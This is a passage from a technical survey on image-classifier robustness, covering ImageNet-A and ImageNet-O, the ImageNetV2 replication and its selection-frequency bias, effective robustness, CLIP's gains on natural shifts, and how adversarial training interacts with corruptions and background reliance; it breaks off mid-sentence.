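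The same paper reports that a model trained on LAION data was much more accurate on test images that closely resembled something in its training set. This may be partly because typical pictures have more close matches and are also easier to classify. But the result also suggests a reason why more data helps with ImageNet-A. A photograph that is unusual among one million images may have many close matches among several hundred million.

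### ImageNet-O: confident answers about unknown objects

Every photograph in ImageNet-A belongs to one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Hendrycks and colleagues also built a companion set, ImageNet-O, from pictures of things outside those classes. A network limited to the 1,000 classes cannot name these things, so the best it can do is answer with low confidence. The researchers started with ImageNet-22K, a larger collection with about 22,000 classes, and removed the images that belonged to the original 1,000. From the rest, they kept pictures that a ResNet-50 assigned to one of the 1,000 classes with high confidence, then picked 2,000 clear images by hand.

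The ImageNet-O test mixes its images of unknown objects with ordinary validation images from 200 of the known classes, about 12,000 images in all, and ranks them from the network's least confident answer to its most confident. If low confidence were a reliable sign of an unknown object, the unknown objects would come first. At any point in the list, precision is the share of images so far that show unknown objects, and recall is the share of all the unknown objects found so far. The area under the precision-recall curve, or AUPR, averages precision over all levels of recall.

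A perfect ranking has an AUPR of 100%. A random ranking has about 16.7%, because 2,000 of the 12,000 images show unknown objects, and the worst possible ranking, with every unknown object at the end, has about 9%. ResNet-50 scored 16.2%, so its confidence separated known from unknown objects no better than chance. ResNet-50 was used to select the images, which lowered its score, but DenseNet-121, which was not used in the selection, scored 16.1%.

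Progress on ImageNet-O was slower than on ImageNet-A. DeiT-base, the best network on both sets, reached an AUPR of only 24.8%. Other ways of measuring confidence did not help, and adding a separate output trained to estimate confidence lowered ResNet-50's score to 14.3%. Pretraining on ImageNet-21K raised the score to 21.86%, but that dataset includes images from ImageNet-O, so the objects were no longer unknown. The same problem makes ImageNet-O unsuitable for most models trained on web images.

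Some of the confident answers may also have been right. Guo cites a 2023 inspection by Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, who found an object from the known classes in 20% of ImageNet-O's images. Choosing images of unknown objects that a classifier labels confidently will naturally favor images that also contain a known object.

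## Comparisons of many models on newly collected photographs

To measure how much accuracy a classifier loses on pictures that were not selected for difficulty, researchers collect new photographs and test as many classifiers on them as they can. ImageNet-A cannot measure this loss because its pictures were selected to be difficult.

### The test sets

These comparisons mostly use the following images:

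- ImageNetV2 repeats the collection of ImageNet's validation images. It has 10,000 new photographs from Flickr, ten for each class.
- ObjectNet, which *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (2025) lists at 50,000 images, shows household and other objects with randomly chosen backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints, so an object's usual setting gives no clue to its class. It shares 113 classes with ImageNet.
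- ImageNet-R has paintings, sculptures and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes. A related set, ImageNet-Sketch, has black-and-white sketches.
- ImageNet-Vid-Robust and YTBB-Robust consist of neighbouring video frames that look alike to people. A model first classifies a central "anchor" frame from each video. In the harder test, it has to classify every similar frame within ten of the anchor correctly.

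All of these are natural shifts, but the harder video test also resembles an adversarial attack because it scores a model on its worst prediction among about twenty slightly different frames.

In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) trained a small network on 464,000 captioned ImageNet photographs and reported its scores on most of these sets. It scored 31.5% on ImageNet, 24.0% on ImageNetV2, 10.9% on ImageNet-R, 9.1% on ObjectNet and 2.7% on ImageNet-Sketch. The network is weak and some of the sets cover fewer classes, so these figures are only a rough guide to each set's difficulty.

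### A repeat of ImageNet's test set

By 2019 researchers had been comparing classifiers on the same ImageNet images for almost a decade, and might have tuned their models to those images. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built ImageNetV2 to find out. They searched Flickr, as ImageNet's creators had, for photographs from about the same period as ImageNet's. They then asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to select every picture that showed a given class. The share of workers who select an image is its selection frequency. Recht and colleagues chose new images whose selection frequencies matched those of ImageNet's images.

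The models lost about 11 to 14 percentage points:

| Network | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 12.3 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |

The order of the models hardly changed, and a straight line fits the results well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

Each point of accuracy gained on ImageNet came with about 1.1 points on ImageNetV2. Recent models should have gained less on the new images if researchers had mainly tuned their models to the old ones. Tuning is therefore an unlikely explanation for the drop, although it could have lowered every model's accuracy on the new images by the same amount. On a new test set built to replicate CIFAR-10's, accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points, and each point gained on the original set came with 1.69 points on the new one.

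Recht and colleagues suspected that their photographs were slightly harder than ImageNet's, so they drew two more test sets from the same candidates. Average accuracy was 3.2 points lower than on ImageNet for images with a selection frequency of at least 0.7, and 2.1 points higher for the ten most frequently selected images in each class. The researchers had removed wrongly labelled images from all three sets, so average accuracy varied by about 14 points depending only on which correctly labelled photographs they chose.

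### How much of the drop is statistical bias

*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) traced most of the drop to how the new images were matched to the old ones. Each selection frequency was a rough estimate because only about ten workers judged each image. The Flickr candidates also included more doubtful pictures than ImageNet, whose creators had already discarded such pictures. A Flickr candidate selected by eight out of ten workers therefore probably had a lower true selection frequency than an ImageNet image with the same result.

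They compare this to matching a pile of fair coins with a pile of rigged coins that always land heads. If someone flips every coin ten times, about one fair coin in a thousand lands heads all ten times and seems to match the rigged ones. On further flips, that coin lands heads only about half the time.

To test the explanation, Engstrom and colleagues showed each image to 40 new workers. These workers selected ImageNet's images 85.2% of the time and ImageNetV2's 80.7%, whereas the original measurements were 71% for ImageNet and 73% for ImageNetV2. They also repeated the matching with five of the original workers per image instead of ten, which makes the estimates noisier. As they expected, the drop in accuracy grew from 12 to 14 points.

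They then estimated how large the drop would have been with a proper match by giving more weight to ImageNetV2 images with high selection frequencies. Using the new frequencies directly reduced the drop from 11.7 points to 5.7. Estimates from even 40 workers are noisy, and correcting for this noise with the jackknife, a standard method, reduced the drop to 4.6. Fitting a model of the true frequencies reduced it to 3.6, give or take 1.5. This last estimate depends on assumptions about the shape of the distributions, but all three methods remove more than half of the drop.

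Classifiers misclassify more of the photographs in ImageNetV2 than in ImageNet, whatever the reason. After the correction, most of the extra errors seem to come from pictures that people also select less readily. The correction also lowers the slope to 1.01 ± 0.09, so it is no longer clear that recent models lose less accuracy than older ones. But a slope of 1 still means that progress on ImageNet carries over to new images. The dispute has little effect on comparisons between models, since they all classify the same photographs.

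### Effective and relative robustness

A model can do better on new photographs just because it is better at classifying images in general. Taori and colleagues give the example of one model whose accuracy falls from 80% to 75% and another whose accuracy falls from 90% to 76%. The second model scores higher on the shifted images but loses almost three times as much. To separate robustness from ordinary accuracy, they first fit a baseline β to models with standard training. It predicts a model's accuracy on the shifted images from its accuracy on the standard test images. Effective robustness is the amount by which a model f beats that prediction:

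ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ is accuracy on the standard test set and acc₂ is accuracy on the shifted one. Relative robustness measures what a training method does to a particular model, where f is the original and f′ is the model after the change:

τ(f′) = acc₂(f′) − acc₂(f)

The table gives an example with invented accuracies, using the line for ImageNetV2 as the baseline. (Taori and colleagues fit their baseline on a logarithmic scale.)

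| Model | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | Baseline | ρ | τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76% | 64.2% | 64.2% | 0 | |
| With method A | 70% | 60.0% | 57.5% | +2.5 | −4.2 |
| With method B | 80% | 68.6% | 68.6% | 0 | +4.4 |

With Method A, the model loses less accuracy than expected on the new photographs, but it still misclassifies more of them than it did before. With Method B, the model classifies more of them correctly, but no more than its higher ImageNet accuracy predicts. Taori and colleagues argue that a useful robustness method should raise both ρ and τ.

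### 204 models in 213 conditions

"Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification" reports tests of 204 ImageNet models in 213 conditions, including seven natural shifts, 38 types of corruption and several PGD attacks. Of the models, 78 had standard training, 86 used a robustness method such as adversarial training or special augmentation, and others were trained on far more data.

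On ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and the anchor frames, most models stayed close to the baseline. The main exceptions among accurate models were trained on more data, and even they gained little on ImageNetV2. A ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes had an effective robustness of 2.1 points, and networks trained on a billion Instagram images had 1.5 points. More data did not always help, since a ResNet-101 trained on 300 million images had −0.23 points. When Taori and colleagues trained networks on smaller random subsets of ImageNet, accuracy fell but effective robustness stayed the same.

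Robustness to synthetic changes poorly predicted robustness on new photographs. Among the models with robustness methods or extra data, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of 0.24 with effective robustness to corruptions and −0.05 with effective robustness to attacks. Recht and colleagues had already found that an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network lost almost exactly as much accuracy on their new CIFAR-10 images as its accuracy on the original test set predicted.

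Adversarial training did raise effective robustness on neighbouring video frames, where the changes are small and models are scored on the worst frame. Adversarially trained models averaged 6.7 points of effective robustness on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 4.9 on YTBB-Robust, meaning they lost less accuracy than expected between the anchor and the worst frame. But their relative robustness, measured for ResNet-50 models, averaged −8.5 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and −0.7 on YTBB-Robust, so ordinary models still classified more of the worst frames correctly.

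Results on ImageNet-R are the clearest counterexample to the claim that synthetic training does not help on natural shifts. Networks trained with both DeepAugment and AugMix had an effective robustness of 11.2 points. A model trained with AdvProp reached 7.5 points, and its 57.8% accuracy was the highest of any model trained without extra data. An adversarially trained network with added denoising layers reached 22.7 points and had a relative robustness of 5.7 points. Models trained with extra data gained up to 29.1 points, though not consistently.

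A plausible reason is that a painting or sculpture keeps an object's shape but often loses the texture it has in photographs. Augmentation and adversarial training both discourage a network from relying on fine texture, which should help it recognize such renditions. A new Flickr photograph has the usual texture, so these methods help less. Whether they improve accuracy on new images therefore depends on how those images differ from the training images.

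### Correlation and cause

These comparisons cannot show what makes a model robust, because nobody assigned training methods at random. The models differ in architecture, data and training all at once, and effective robustness adjusts only for ordinary accuracy. For example, Taori and colleagues found that results on brightened or blurred images predicted robustness on new photographs better than many other synthetic tests. But models trained on such images did not become much more robust on new photographs.

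A correlation near zero does not rule out a shared cause. Among accurate models, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 hardly exceeded two percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval for a single score on 10,000 images is about one point either way. When models differ so little, measurement noise can hide a real relationship. Existing methods might also remove only part of a shared cause, since adversarial training still lets a network rely on the background. Still, the correlation of −0.05 suggests that in 2020, choosing the model that best resisted attacks did not help find one that would do unusually well on new photographs.

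### Accuracy on the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, tested how widely the straight-line pattern holds. They trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to transformers, and plotted each model's accuracy on data like its training data against its accuracy on shifted data. They converted both accuracies with Φ⁻¹, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. On this scale, a straight line explained 99.6% of the variation between models on ImageNetV2, 99.0% on foggy CIFAR-10 images and 98.4% on satellite photographs from later years. Changing a model's size, training time or number of training images moved it along the line.

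Recht and colleagues had suggested how such a line could arise. Suppose every image has a difficulty, every model has a skill s, and the probability of a correct answer is Φ(s − difficulty). If the difficulties follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the model's accuracy is

Φ((s − μ)/√(σ² + 1))

The same formula holds for a second test set with its own μ and σ, so the models' accuracies on the two sets lie on a straight line after conversion with Φ⁻¹. For example, suppose σ is 1 for both sets and the mean difficulty μ is 0 for the old images and 0.5 for the new ones. A model with a skill of 1 then scores 76% on the old images and 64% on the new, and a model with a skill of 1.3 scores 82% and 71%. These drops are close to the real ones on ImageNetV2. A uniform increase in difficulty would therefore be enough to produce such drops, though Recht and colleagues do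 not claim that this is the true explanation.

Miller and colleagues derive a similar line for linear classifiers when each class is a Gaussian cloud. Their shift moves the clouds' centres, partly in a random direction. In high dimensions, that direction is almost at right angles to the one the classifier uses, so this part of the shift has little effect. With 100,000 dimensions, only about 0.3% of a typical random movement lies along the classifier's direction. An attacker who knows the classifier can put all of the movement along that direction, and equally accurate classifiers may then lose very different amounts of accuracy. Photographers do not choose their pictures based on a classifier's weights, so this would help explain why resistance to attacks is such a poor predictor of accuracy on new photographs. But the theorem covers only linear classifiers and idealised data.

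The pattern also has exceptions among real images. Models with 95% accuracy on microscope images of breast tissue from the hospitals in their training data scored anywhere from 50% (chance) to 95% on images from a new hospital. On photographs from wildlife cameras in new locations, models first trained on ImageNet followed a different line from models trained only on wildlife images.

Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10 images was another exception, and a line explained only 44% of the variation. The line explained 93% when Miller and colleagues gave the noise the same covariance as the images, so that it varied most in the directions where the images vary most. Ordinary Gaussian noise is equally strong in every direction, including those in which images hardly vary. In the Gaussian analysis by Ilyas and colleagues, those directions were also the easiest for an attacker to exploit. This fits the link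 Ford and colleagues found between noise and attacks, and suggests that noise is a special case among ordinary shifts.

In *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024), Sanyal, Hu and colleagues show that wrong training labels combined with irrelevant features can also reverse the pattern, so that models with higher accuracy on familiar data do worse on shifted data. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) reports that misleading correlations in the training data can bend the line relating the two accuracies into a moon shape. The pattern also does not extend to detecting unfamiliar objects, the task that ImageNet-O tests. In *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026), performance on that task first rose and then fell as ordinary accuracy increased.

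### CLIP and a ResNet-101 of equal accuracy

OpenAI's CLIP (2021) was among the first models to score well above the line on several sets of new photographs. Its image network and text network were trained together on 400 million images and their captions. Training used a contrastive loss, which is low when the networks produce similar outputs for an image and its own caption, and different outputs for an image and other captions. To classify a picture, CLIP compares it with a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and chooses the closest. This is called zero-shot classification, because CLIP needs no training on ImageNet's labelled images.

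*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) compares CLIP with a ResNet-101 that has the same accuracy on ImageNet. The ResNet-101 made five times as many mistakes on seven datasets with natural distribution shifts as on ImageNet's validation images. Zero-shot CLIP models reduced the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and on the shifted datasets by up to 75%. Fang and colleagues report that CLIP models lost 6 points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, compared with 12 for most ImageNet models.

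Part of this advantage comes from not training on ImageNet. A network trained on ImageNet can learn patterns that work better on ImageNet's own test images than on new ones. Miller and colleagues similarly found that ImageNet networks used to classify CIFAR-10 images without further training lost less accuracy on the new CIFAR-10 test images than networks trained on CIFAR-10 did. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) reports that CLIP becomes less robust when fine-tuned on ImageNet but remains clearly more robust than ordinary ImageNet models, so zero-shot use cannot explain the whole advantage.

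*Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) found that CLIP had high effective robustness on all seven natural shifts but no improvement over standard models on the corrupted images of ImageNet-C. By contrast, augmentation can improve robustness to corruptions without improving it on new photographs.

### Why CLIP does better

CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in several ways at once, so the comparison with ResNet-101 could not show which difference mattered. Fang and colleagues tested five possible explanations: the number of training images, the kind of images, the captions, the text prompts used for classification, and the contrastive loss. Taori and colleagues' experiments with smaller parts of ImageNet had already provided evidence against the first.

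To test whether captions make a network robust, one experiment paired 463,622 ImageNet training images with their original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags. It compared a network trained on the images and this text, in the same way as CLIP, with one trained on the same images and their usual class labels. Both followed roughly the same line as other ImageNet models, so captions alone did not make a network robust.

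They also tried the opposite change on YFCC-15M, a set of 15 million captioned photographs from Flickr. They trained a network on the images without their text, then searched the captions for ImageNet class names and used the matches as ordinary labels. This network performed about as well as one trained with CLIP's method on the same data. Fang and colleagues conclude that CLIP's robustness comes almost entirely from its more diverse training images, and that captions help mainly by making such images usable without hand labelling. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) notes that other methods of training on images and text also produced strong robustness, which also suggests that CLIP's particular loss is not essential.

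These experiments are better evidence about cause than a comparison of finished models, because they change one thing at a time. But the networks trained on ImageNet captions reached only about 31.5% accuracy on ImageNet, and captions might matter more in larger models. The experiments also don't show which property of the images matters. A diverse collection might teach a network more general features, or it might be more likely to contain pictures that resemble the test images.

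*Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* tests whether CLIP does well because its training data contains images similar to the test images. The researchers removed training images that were more similar to the test images than anything in ImageNet's training set, and trained CLIP models on the rest. These models lost little accuracy and remained far more robust than ImageNet models with the same ordinary accuracy. Close matches to the test images therefore cannot explain most of CLIP's advantage. Looser similarities may still help, since the remaining data could include many drawings of an object that do not closely resemble any test drawing.

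The result fits the conclusion that the kind of training images matters, but nobody has yet isolated what makes a collection useful. It also does not show whether OpenAI's own CLIP models had seen test images. *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) notes that OpenAI has not released the models' training data, so outsiders have to rely on OpenAI's own check for overlap.

### Newer vision-language models

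Researchers still use these test sets for models derived from CLIP. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026), for example, uses ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-A. These test sets cover only some of the kinds of images that such models now receive. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) warns that models that score well on everyday photographs may do much worse on medical images, charts and screenshots.

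*Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 vision-language models, including ordinary CLIP, CLIP models that other researchers had fine-tuned on adversarial examples, and SigLIP2, a newer family trained on images and captions with a different loss. The classification tests used 1,000 computer-generated animal pictures, photographs of objects with misleading words attached, and ImageNet-A. A search program had looked for descriptions for the animal pictures, such as an animal stretching on a foggy day, that led to misclassified images.

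The adversarially fine-tuned models scored 34.17% on ImageNet-A and 31.6% on the photographs with misleading words, lower than ordinary CLIP on both. Ordinary CLIP scored only 38.25% on the generated animals. SigLIP2 did best in nearly every test. Jia and colleagues conclude that training against computed perturbations does not make models more robust to natural difficulties and may make them less so.

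This agrees with the earlier results on ImageNetV2, but none of the tests used new photographs collected without regard to difficulty, and Jia and colleagues did not calculate effective robustness. They describe accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images as comparable, but scores on ImageNet-A change so steeply with ordinary accuracy that even a small drop from fine-tuning could explain part of the gap. SigLIP2 differs from CLIP in both training data and loss function, so its lead does not show which made it more robust.

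## Training experiments: does protection against one failure carry over to the other?

Researchers train the same architecture with and without protection against one failure, then test both networks on the other. For example, they can isolate the effect of adversarial training on performance on shifted images by testing networks trained with and without it on those images.

### Low and high spatial frequencies

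Ford and colleagues found that adversarial training and noise training made CIFAR-10 networks perform better on images with noise or blur but worse on images with fog or low contrast. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) tried to explain this difference in terms of the images' spatial frequencies.

A row of pixels has a low frequency if its brightness rises and falls once from one end to the other, and the highest frequency the grid allows if it alternates between light and dark at every pixel. The Fourier transform represents any image as a sum of waves of brightness, each with its own direction, frequency and strength. Low-frequency waves make up the broad shading and large shapes, and high-frequency waves make up the fine detail.

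Photographs consist mostly of low frequencies. Gaussian noise is equally strong at every frequency, so it changes high frequencies proportionally much more. Many kinds of blur also change mainly high frequencies, while fog and contrast changes mainly affect low ones. Yin and colleagues suspected that both training methods teach a network to ignore high frequencies and rely more on low ones.

To test this, they drew a Fourier heat map for each network:

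1. Choose one frequency and direction, and make a pattern that contains only that wave.
2. Scale the pattern to a fixed strength (an ℓ2 norm of 4 for CIFAR-10), give it a random sign, and add it to 1,000 test images.
3. Record the network's error rate as a colour on the map, with low frequencies at the centre and high ones towards the edges.
4. Repeat for every other frequency and direction.

The ordinary network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. Adversarial training and noise training greatly reduced errors at high frequencies but slightly increased them at the lowest. When Yin and colleagues added noise containing only the lowest frequencies, the ordinary network's error rate was less than half that of either the adversarially trained or the noise-trained network.

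They also trained a network behind a filter that removed high frequencies from every image. Its accuracy rose from 56.8% to 87.7% on glass blur but fell from 90.0% to 81.9% on fog and from 82.3% to 69.2% on low contrast. The training used no attacks or noise, so the result is good evidence that relying on low frequencies can produce the same pattern of gains and losses.

### Where the frequency account fails

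Frequency is not the whole explanation, because training on low-frequency noise can reduce accuracy on fog. Yin and colleagues trained a network on "fog noise", which is random but has the same average strength as fog at each frequency. The network became more robust to low-frequency waves, but its accuracy fell at every level of fog severity, from 74.29% to 46.26% at the most severe.

They suggest that a network can learn to ignore high frequencies fairly easily but not low ones, because those carry most of the image's content. Fog noise also matches only fog's average strength at each frequency. Real fog lightens a scene and reduces its contrast in a structured way that random waves don't reproduce.

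Another experiment suggests that relying on low frequencies isn't always harmful. For *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023) added a penalty to the training loss that made a ResNet-50 most sensitive to low frequencies. They tested it on mildly corrupted images from 25 ImageNet classes:

| Training | Unaltered images | Fog | Low contrast |
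|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.6% | 44.6% | 40.9% |
| Low-frequency penalty | 83.8% | 46.7% | 46.6% |
| Adversarial, ℓ2 budget 3 | 81.8% | 13.7% | 18.5% |

The penalty slightly improved accuracy on fog and low contrast, while adversarial training severely reduced it. Adversarial training may make a network depend on even lower frequencies than the penalty does, or it may harm accuracy in some other way. Either way, a network's reliance on low frequencies is not enough to predict its accuracy on fog.

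Attacks can also use low frequencies. Yin and colleagues found that perturbations against an ordinary CIFAR-10 network were spread across all frequencies, while those against an adversarially trained one were mostly low-frequency. Krishnamachari and colleagues found that perturbations generally match the frequencies to which the attacked network is most sensitive, which depend on the dataset, training method and architecture. This helps explain why JPEG compression, which mainly removes fine detail, failed as a defence.

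More varied augmentation avoided much of the trade-off. AutoAugment trains a network on a mix of image transformations that a search program chose to improve ordinary accuracy. Yin and colleagues removed its brightness and contrast changes because the test also included those. The remaining mix still raised average accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images from 77% to 86%. Accuracy was about 95% on fog and low contrast, and it fell only on pixelated images.

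Adversarial training raised the average to 81%, but its mean corruption error was 108%, worse than the ordinary network's baseline of 100%. That measure heavily penalises new errors on easy corruptions. On brightened images, for example, adversarial training raised the error rate from 5% to 13%.

### Smaller perturbation budgets

Researchers have disagreed about whether adversarial training helps with corruptions at all. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) reports that it can greatly reduce accuracy on ImageNet-C, especially on fog and contrast, and that it also reduced accuracy on corrupted MNIST digits. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, object that earlier studies used published robust models without adjusting the perturbation budget. They trained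 ResNet-18 networks with several budgets and tested them on corrupted CIFAR-10 images:

| Training | Unaltered images | Corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.1% | 74.6% |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ budget 1/255 | 93.3% | 82.7% |
| Adversarial, ℓ2 budget 0.1 | 93.6% | 83.4% |
| AugMix | 95.0% | 86.6% |

A network trained at the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 classified only 73.8% of corrupted images correctly. Training with such a large budget had lowered accuracy on ordinary images so much that the network's greater robustness didn't make up for it. Resistance to attacks doesn't extend far beyond the training budget, so the networks that did best on corruptions, which were trained with smaller budgets, would offer little protection against the attacks researchers usually test.

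The gains were also much smaller on larger photographs. On a version of ImageNet with 100 classes, accuracy on corrupted images rose from 47.5% to only 47.7% with ℓ∞ training and 48.4% with ℓ2 training. On CIFAR-10, even training with the small ℓ2 budget reduced accuracy on images with fog or low contrast. Kireev and colleagues chose the budgets based on accuracy on the test corruptions, which could inflate the gains, but they report the same results when they chose the budgets using separate corruptions.

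Kireev and colleagues also explain why training on noise can work less well than adversarial training. Nearly all noisy copies of an image lie at about the same distance from it, so training only on such copies leaves out images much closer to the original. When they trained a network on noise with σ = 0.05, its loss was lowest on images with almost that much noise and higher on clean images. Adversarial training also covers smaller changes, because it searches for the image with the highest loss anywhere within the allowed distance.

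Training on equal parts of clean images and images with stronger noise largely fixed the problem, raising accuracy on corrupted images from 80.5% to 85.0%. That is better than adversarial training alone, but the test includes Gaussian noise, which gives an advantage to networks trained on it.

Kireev and colleagues then perturbed the network's internal features as well as the pixels during training. Adding this method to the strongest version of AugMix raised accuracy on corrupted images from 88.6% to 89.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 59.3% to 61.1% on the 100 ImageNet classes. Adversarial perturbations can therefore improve accuracy on corrupted images beyond what ordinary augmentation achieves alone.

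### Separate normalisation for perturbed images

AdvProp uses adversarial examples primarily to make a classifier more accurate and secondarily to make it resist attacks. In *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019) argue that clean and perturbed images have different internal statistics and shouldn't share batch normalisation. During training, clean images therefore pass through the main normalisation layers and perturbed images through an auxiliary set, while both share the remaining weights. The deployed network omits the auxiliary layers, as *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) explains.

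AdvProp improved EfficientNet-B7 by 0.7 points on ImageNet and 6.5 on ImageNet-C. The much larger gain on ImageNet-C suggests that training on crafted perturbations can help with corruptions.

AdvProp's separate normalisation layers may not be necessary for robustness to corruption. In Kireev and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, AdvProp scored 82.9% on corrupted images, about the same as ordinary adversarial training with small perturbations. It kept more accuracy on unaltered images, at 94.7% compared with 93.3% for ℓ∞ adversarial training. AdvProp also makes training take much more computation, which led other researchers to develop *Fast AdvProp* (2022), a version that needs less.

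### Are the two kinds of robustness independent?

Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019), in *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?*, tested both directions. They trained ResNet-18 networks on five broad ImageNet classes and divided each network's accuracy on altered images by its accuracy on clean ones. A score of 1 means that the alteration did no harm. The table shows some of their ten common perturbations:

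| Training | Noise | Blur | Contrast | Brightness | Shifted position | Average of all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Adversarial, with PGD | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.85 |

Adversarial training made networks much more robust to some perturbations and much less robust to others, and these effects happened to cancel out in the average. Laugros and colleagues conclude from the equal averages that the two kinds of robustness are independent, but the average also depends on which perturbations are in the test. They kept only one type of noise and one type of blur, because training on one type also protected against the others. ImageNet-C has three types of noise and four of blur, so adversarial training would have looked better on a similar mixture.

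Their results in the other direction are stronger evidence. Training on all ten common perturbations raised the average score from 0.85 to 0.97 but gave no protection against attacks. The trained network scored 0.01 under a white-box PGD attack, and the ordinary network scored 0.00. With scores this low, the test could have missed a modest gain, such as the one Ford and colleagues found from training on noise. Black-box PGD attacks were weaker and left room for such a gain to show, but both networks scored 0.73 against them.

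### Why adversarial training can increase reliance on backgrounds

A background is a spurious feature if it usually goes with a class in the training data but doesn't determine the class. In *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) argue that adversarial training can increase a network's use of backgrounds, even though the small perturbations it trains against cannot replace a background.

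Their theorem concerns a linear model that predicts a number Y from normally distributed features X. Only the core features affect Y directly, but the spurious ones are correlated with them. For a model with weights θ, the average squared error under the worst allowed perturbation is

L(θ) = (1 − 2/π)σ_θ² + (√(2/π) σ_θ + ε‖θ‖_q)²

Here σ_θ is the typical size of the model's error on unaltered data, and ε is the largest change the attacker can make to an input, measured in the ℓp norm. The term ε‖θ‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1, is the farthest that change can move the prediction. Adversarial training therefore has to keep both ordinary errors and ‖θ‖_q small, and using spurious features can make ‖θ‖_q smaller.

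Suppose an object feature and a background feature almost always have the same value. A model could give the object a weight of 1 and the background 0, or give each 0.5, and predict about equally well. For an ℓ2 attacker, q is 2, and splitting the weight equally reduces ‖θ‖₂ from 1 to 0.71. Using the background therefore makes the model harder to attack. But if the background later has the opposite value, the two features cancel and the model predicts zero.

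For an ℓ∞ attacker, q is 1, and the absolute weights sum to 1 in both cases, so sharing brings no benefit. Using the spurious feature does help if it has a larger scale. If the background's values are three times as large as the object's, a background weight of one third gives the same prediction and reduces the attacker's influence by two thirds.

### Backgrounds in trained image classifiers

Moayeri and colleagues then tested 20 adversarially trained ImageNet networks, all ResNet-18s or ResNet-50s. Half had been trained against ℓ2 attacks and half against ℓ∞ attacks, with five attack budgets for each combination of architecture and attack type. One test used images of objects from nine broad classes pasted onto new backgrounds, taken either from other pictures of the same class or from random pictures. The difference in accuracy between the two versions shows how much a network relies on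 the background matching the object.

Nine of the ten ℓ2 networks had a larger difference than their ordinary counterparts, but only five of the ten ℓ∞ networks did. A ResNet-50 trained with an ℓ2 budget of 5 lost 18.9% of its accuracy on random backgrounds, compared with 9.7% for an ordinary ResNet-50.

Another test used Waterbirds, a set of pictures of land birds and water birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. In 95% of the training pictures, the background matches the bird. Moayeri and colleagues retrained only the last layer of each network on these pictures. All ten ℓ2 networks and six of the ten ℓ∞ networks then lost more accuracy than ordinary networks when the background didn't match.

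The results for ℓ2 training are consistent and agree with the theorem, while those for ℓ∞ training are close to chance. Even the ℓ2 results might have another explanation, because adversarially trained networks are worse at recognising objects in general, and any weaker network might depend more on the background. A comparison with ordinary networks of equal accuracy would help to settle this.

The evidence from ObjectNet, a set of photographs of household objects in unusual positions, is weaker. Adversarially trained networks kept a smaller share of their ImageNet accuracy on ObjectNet than ordinary networks did, which Moayeri and colleagues attribute to spurious features. But less accurate networks can keep a smaller share even without adversarial training. In Recht and colleagues' linear fit for ImageNetV2, a network with 76% accuracy on ImageNet keeps 84% of that accuracy, and one with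 60% keeps 77%.

Moayeri and colleagues also showed that a spurious feature can make a network harder to attack. They slightly tinted CIFAR-10 images, mostly red for five classes and green for the other five. The more reliably the tint matched the class, the better the networks resisted attacks on test images with the same tints. A spurious feature may have this effect when an attacker cannot easily reverse it, whereas non-robust features make a network easier to attack.

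### Conditions under which perturbations help

Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, found cases in which training on perturbed data makes a classifier rely less on a spurious feature. They studied linear classifiers with one core and one spurious feature. They varied how often the spurious feature agreed with the label in training, and how far apart the two classes lay on each feature relative to their spread (the feature's separability).

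To make the mathematics manageable, they replaced adversarial training with two stages. They first trained a classifier on clean data, then used it to perturb the data and trained a new classifier on the perturbed data. They then measured accuracy on clean data in which the spurious feature agreed with the label only half the time.

When the spurious feature nearly always agreed with the label and was easier to separate than the core feature, both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ perturbations could reduce accuracy. But ℓ∞ perturbations could increase it in two situations:

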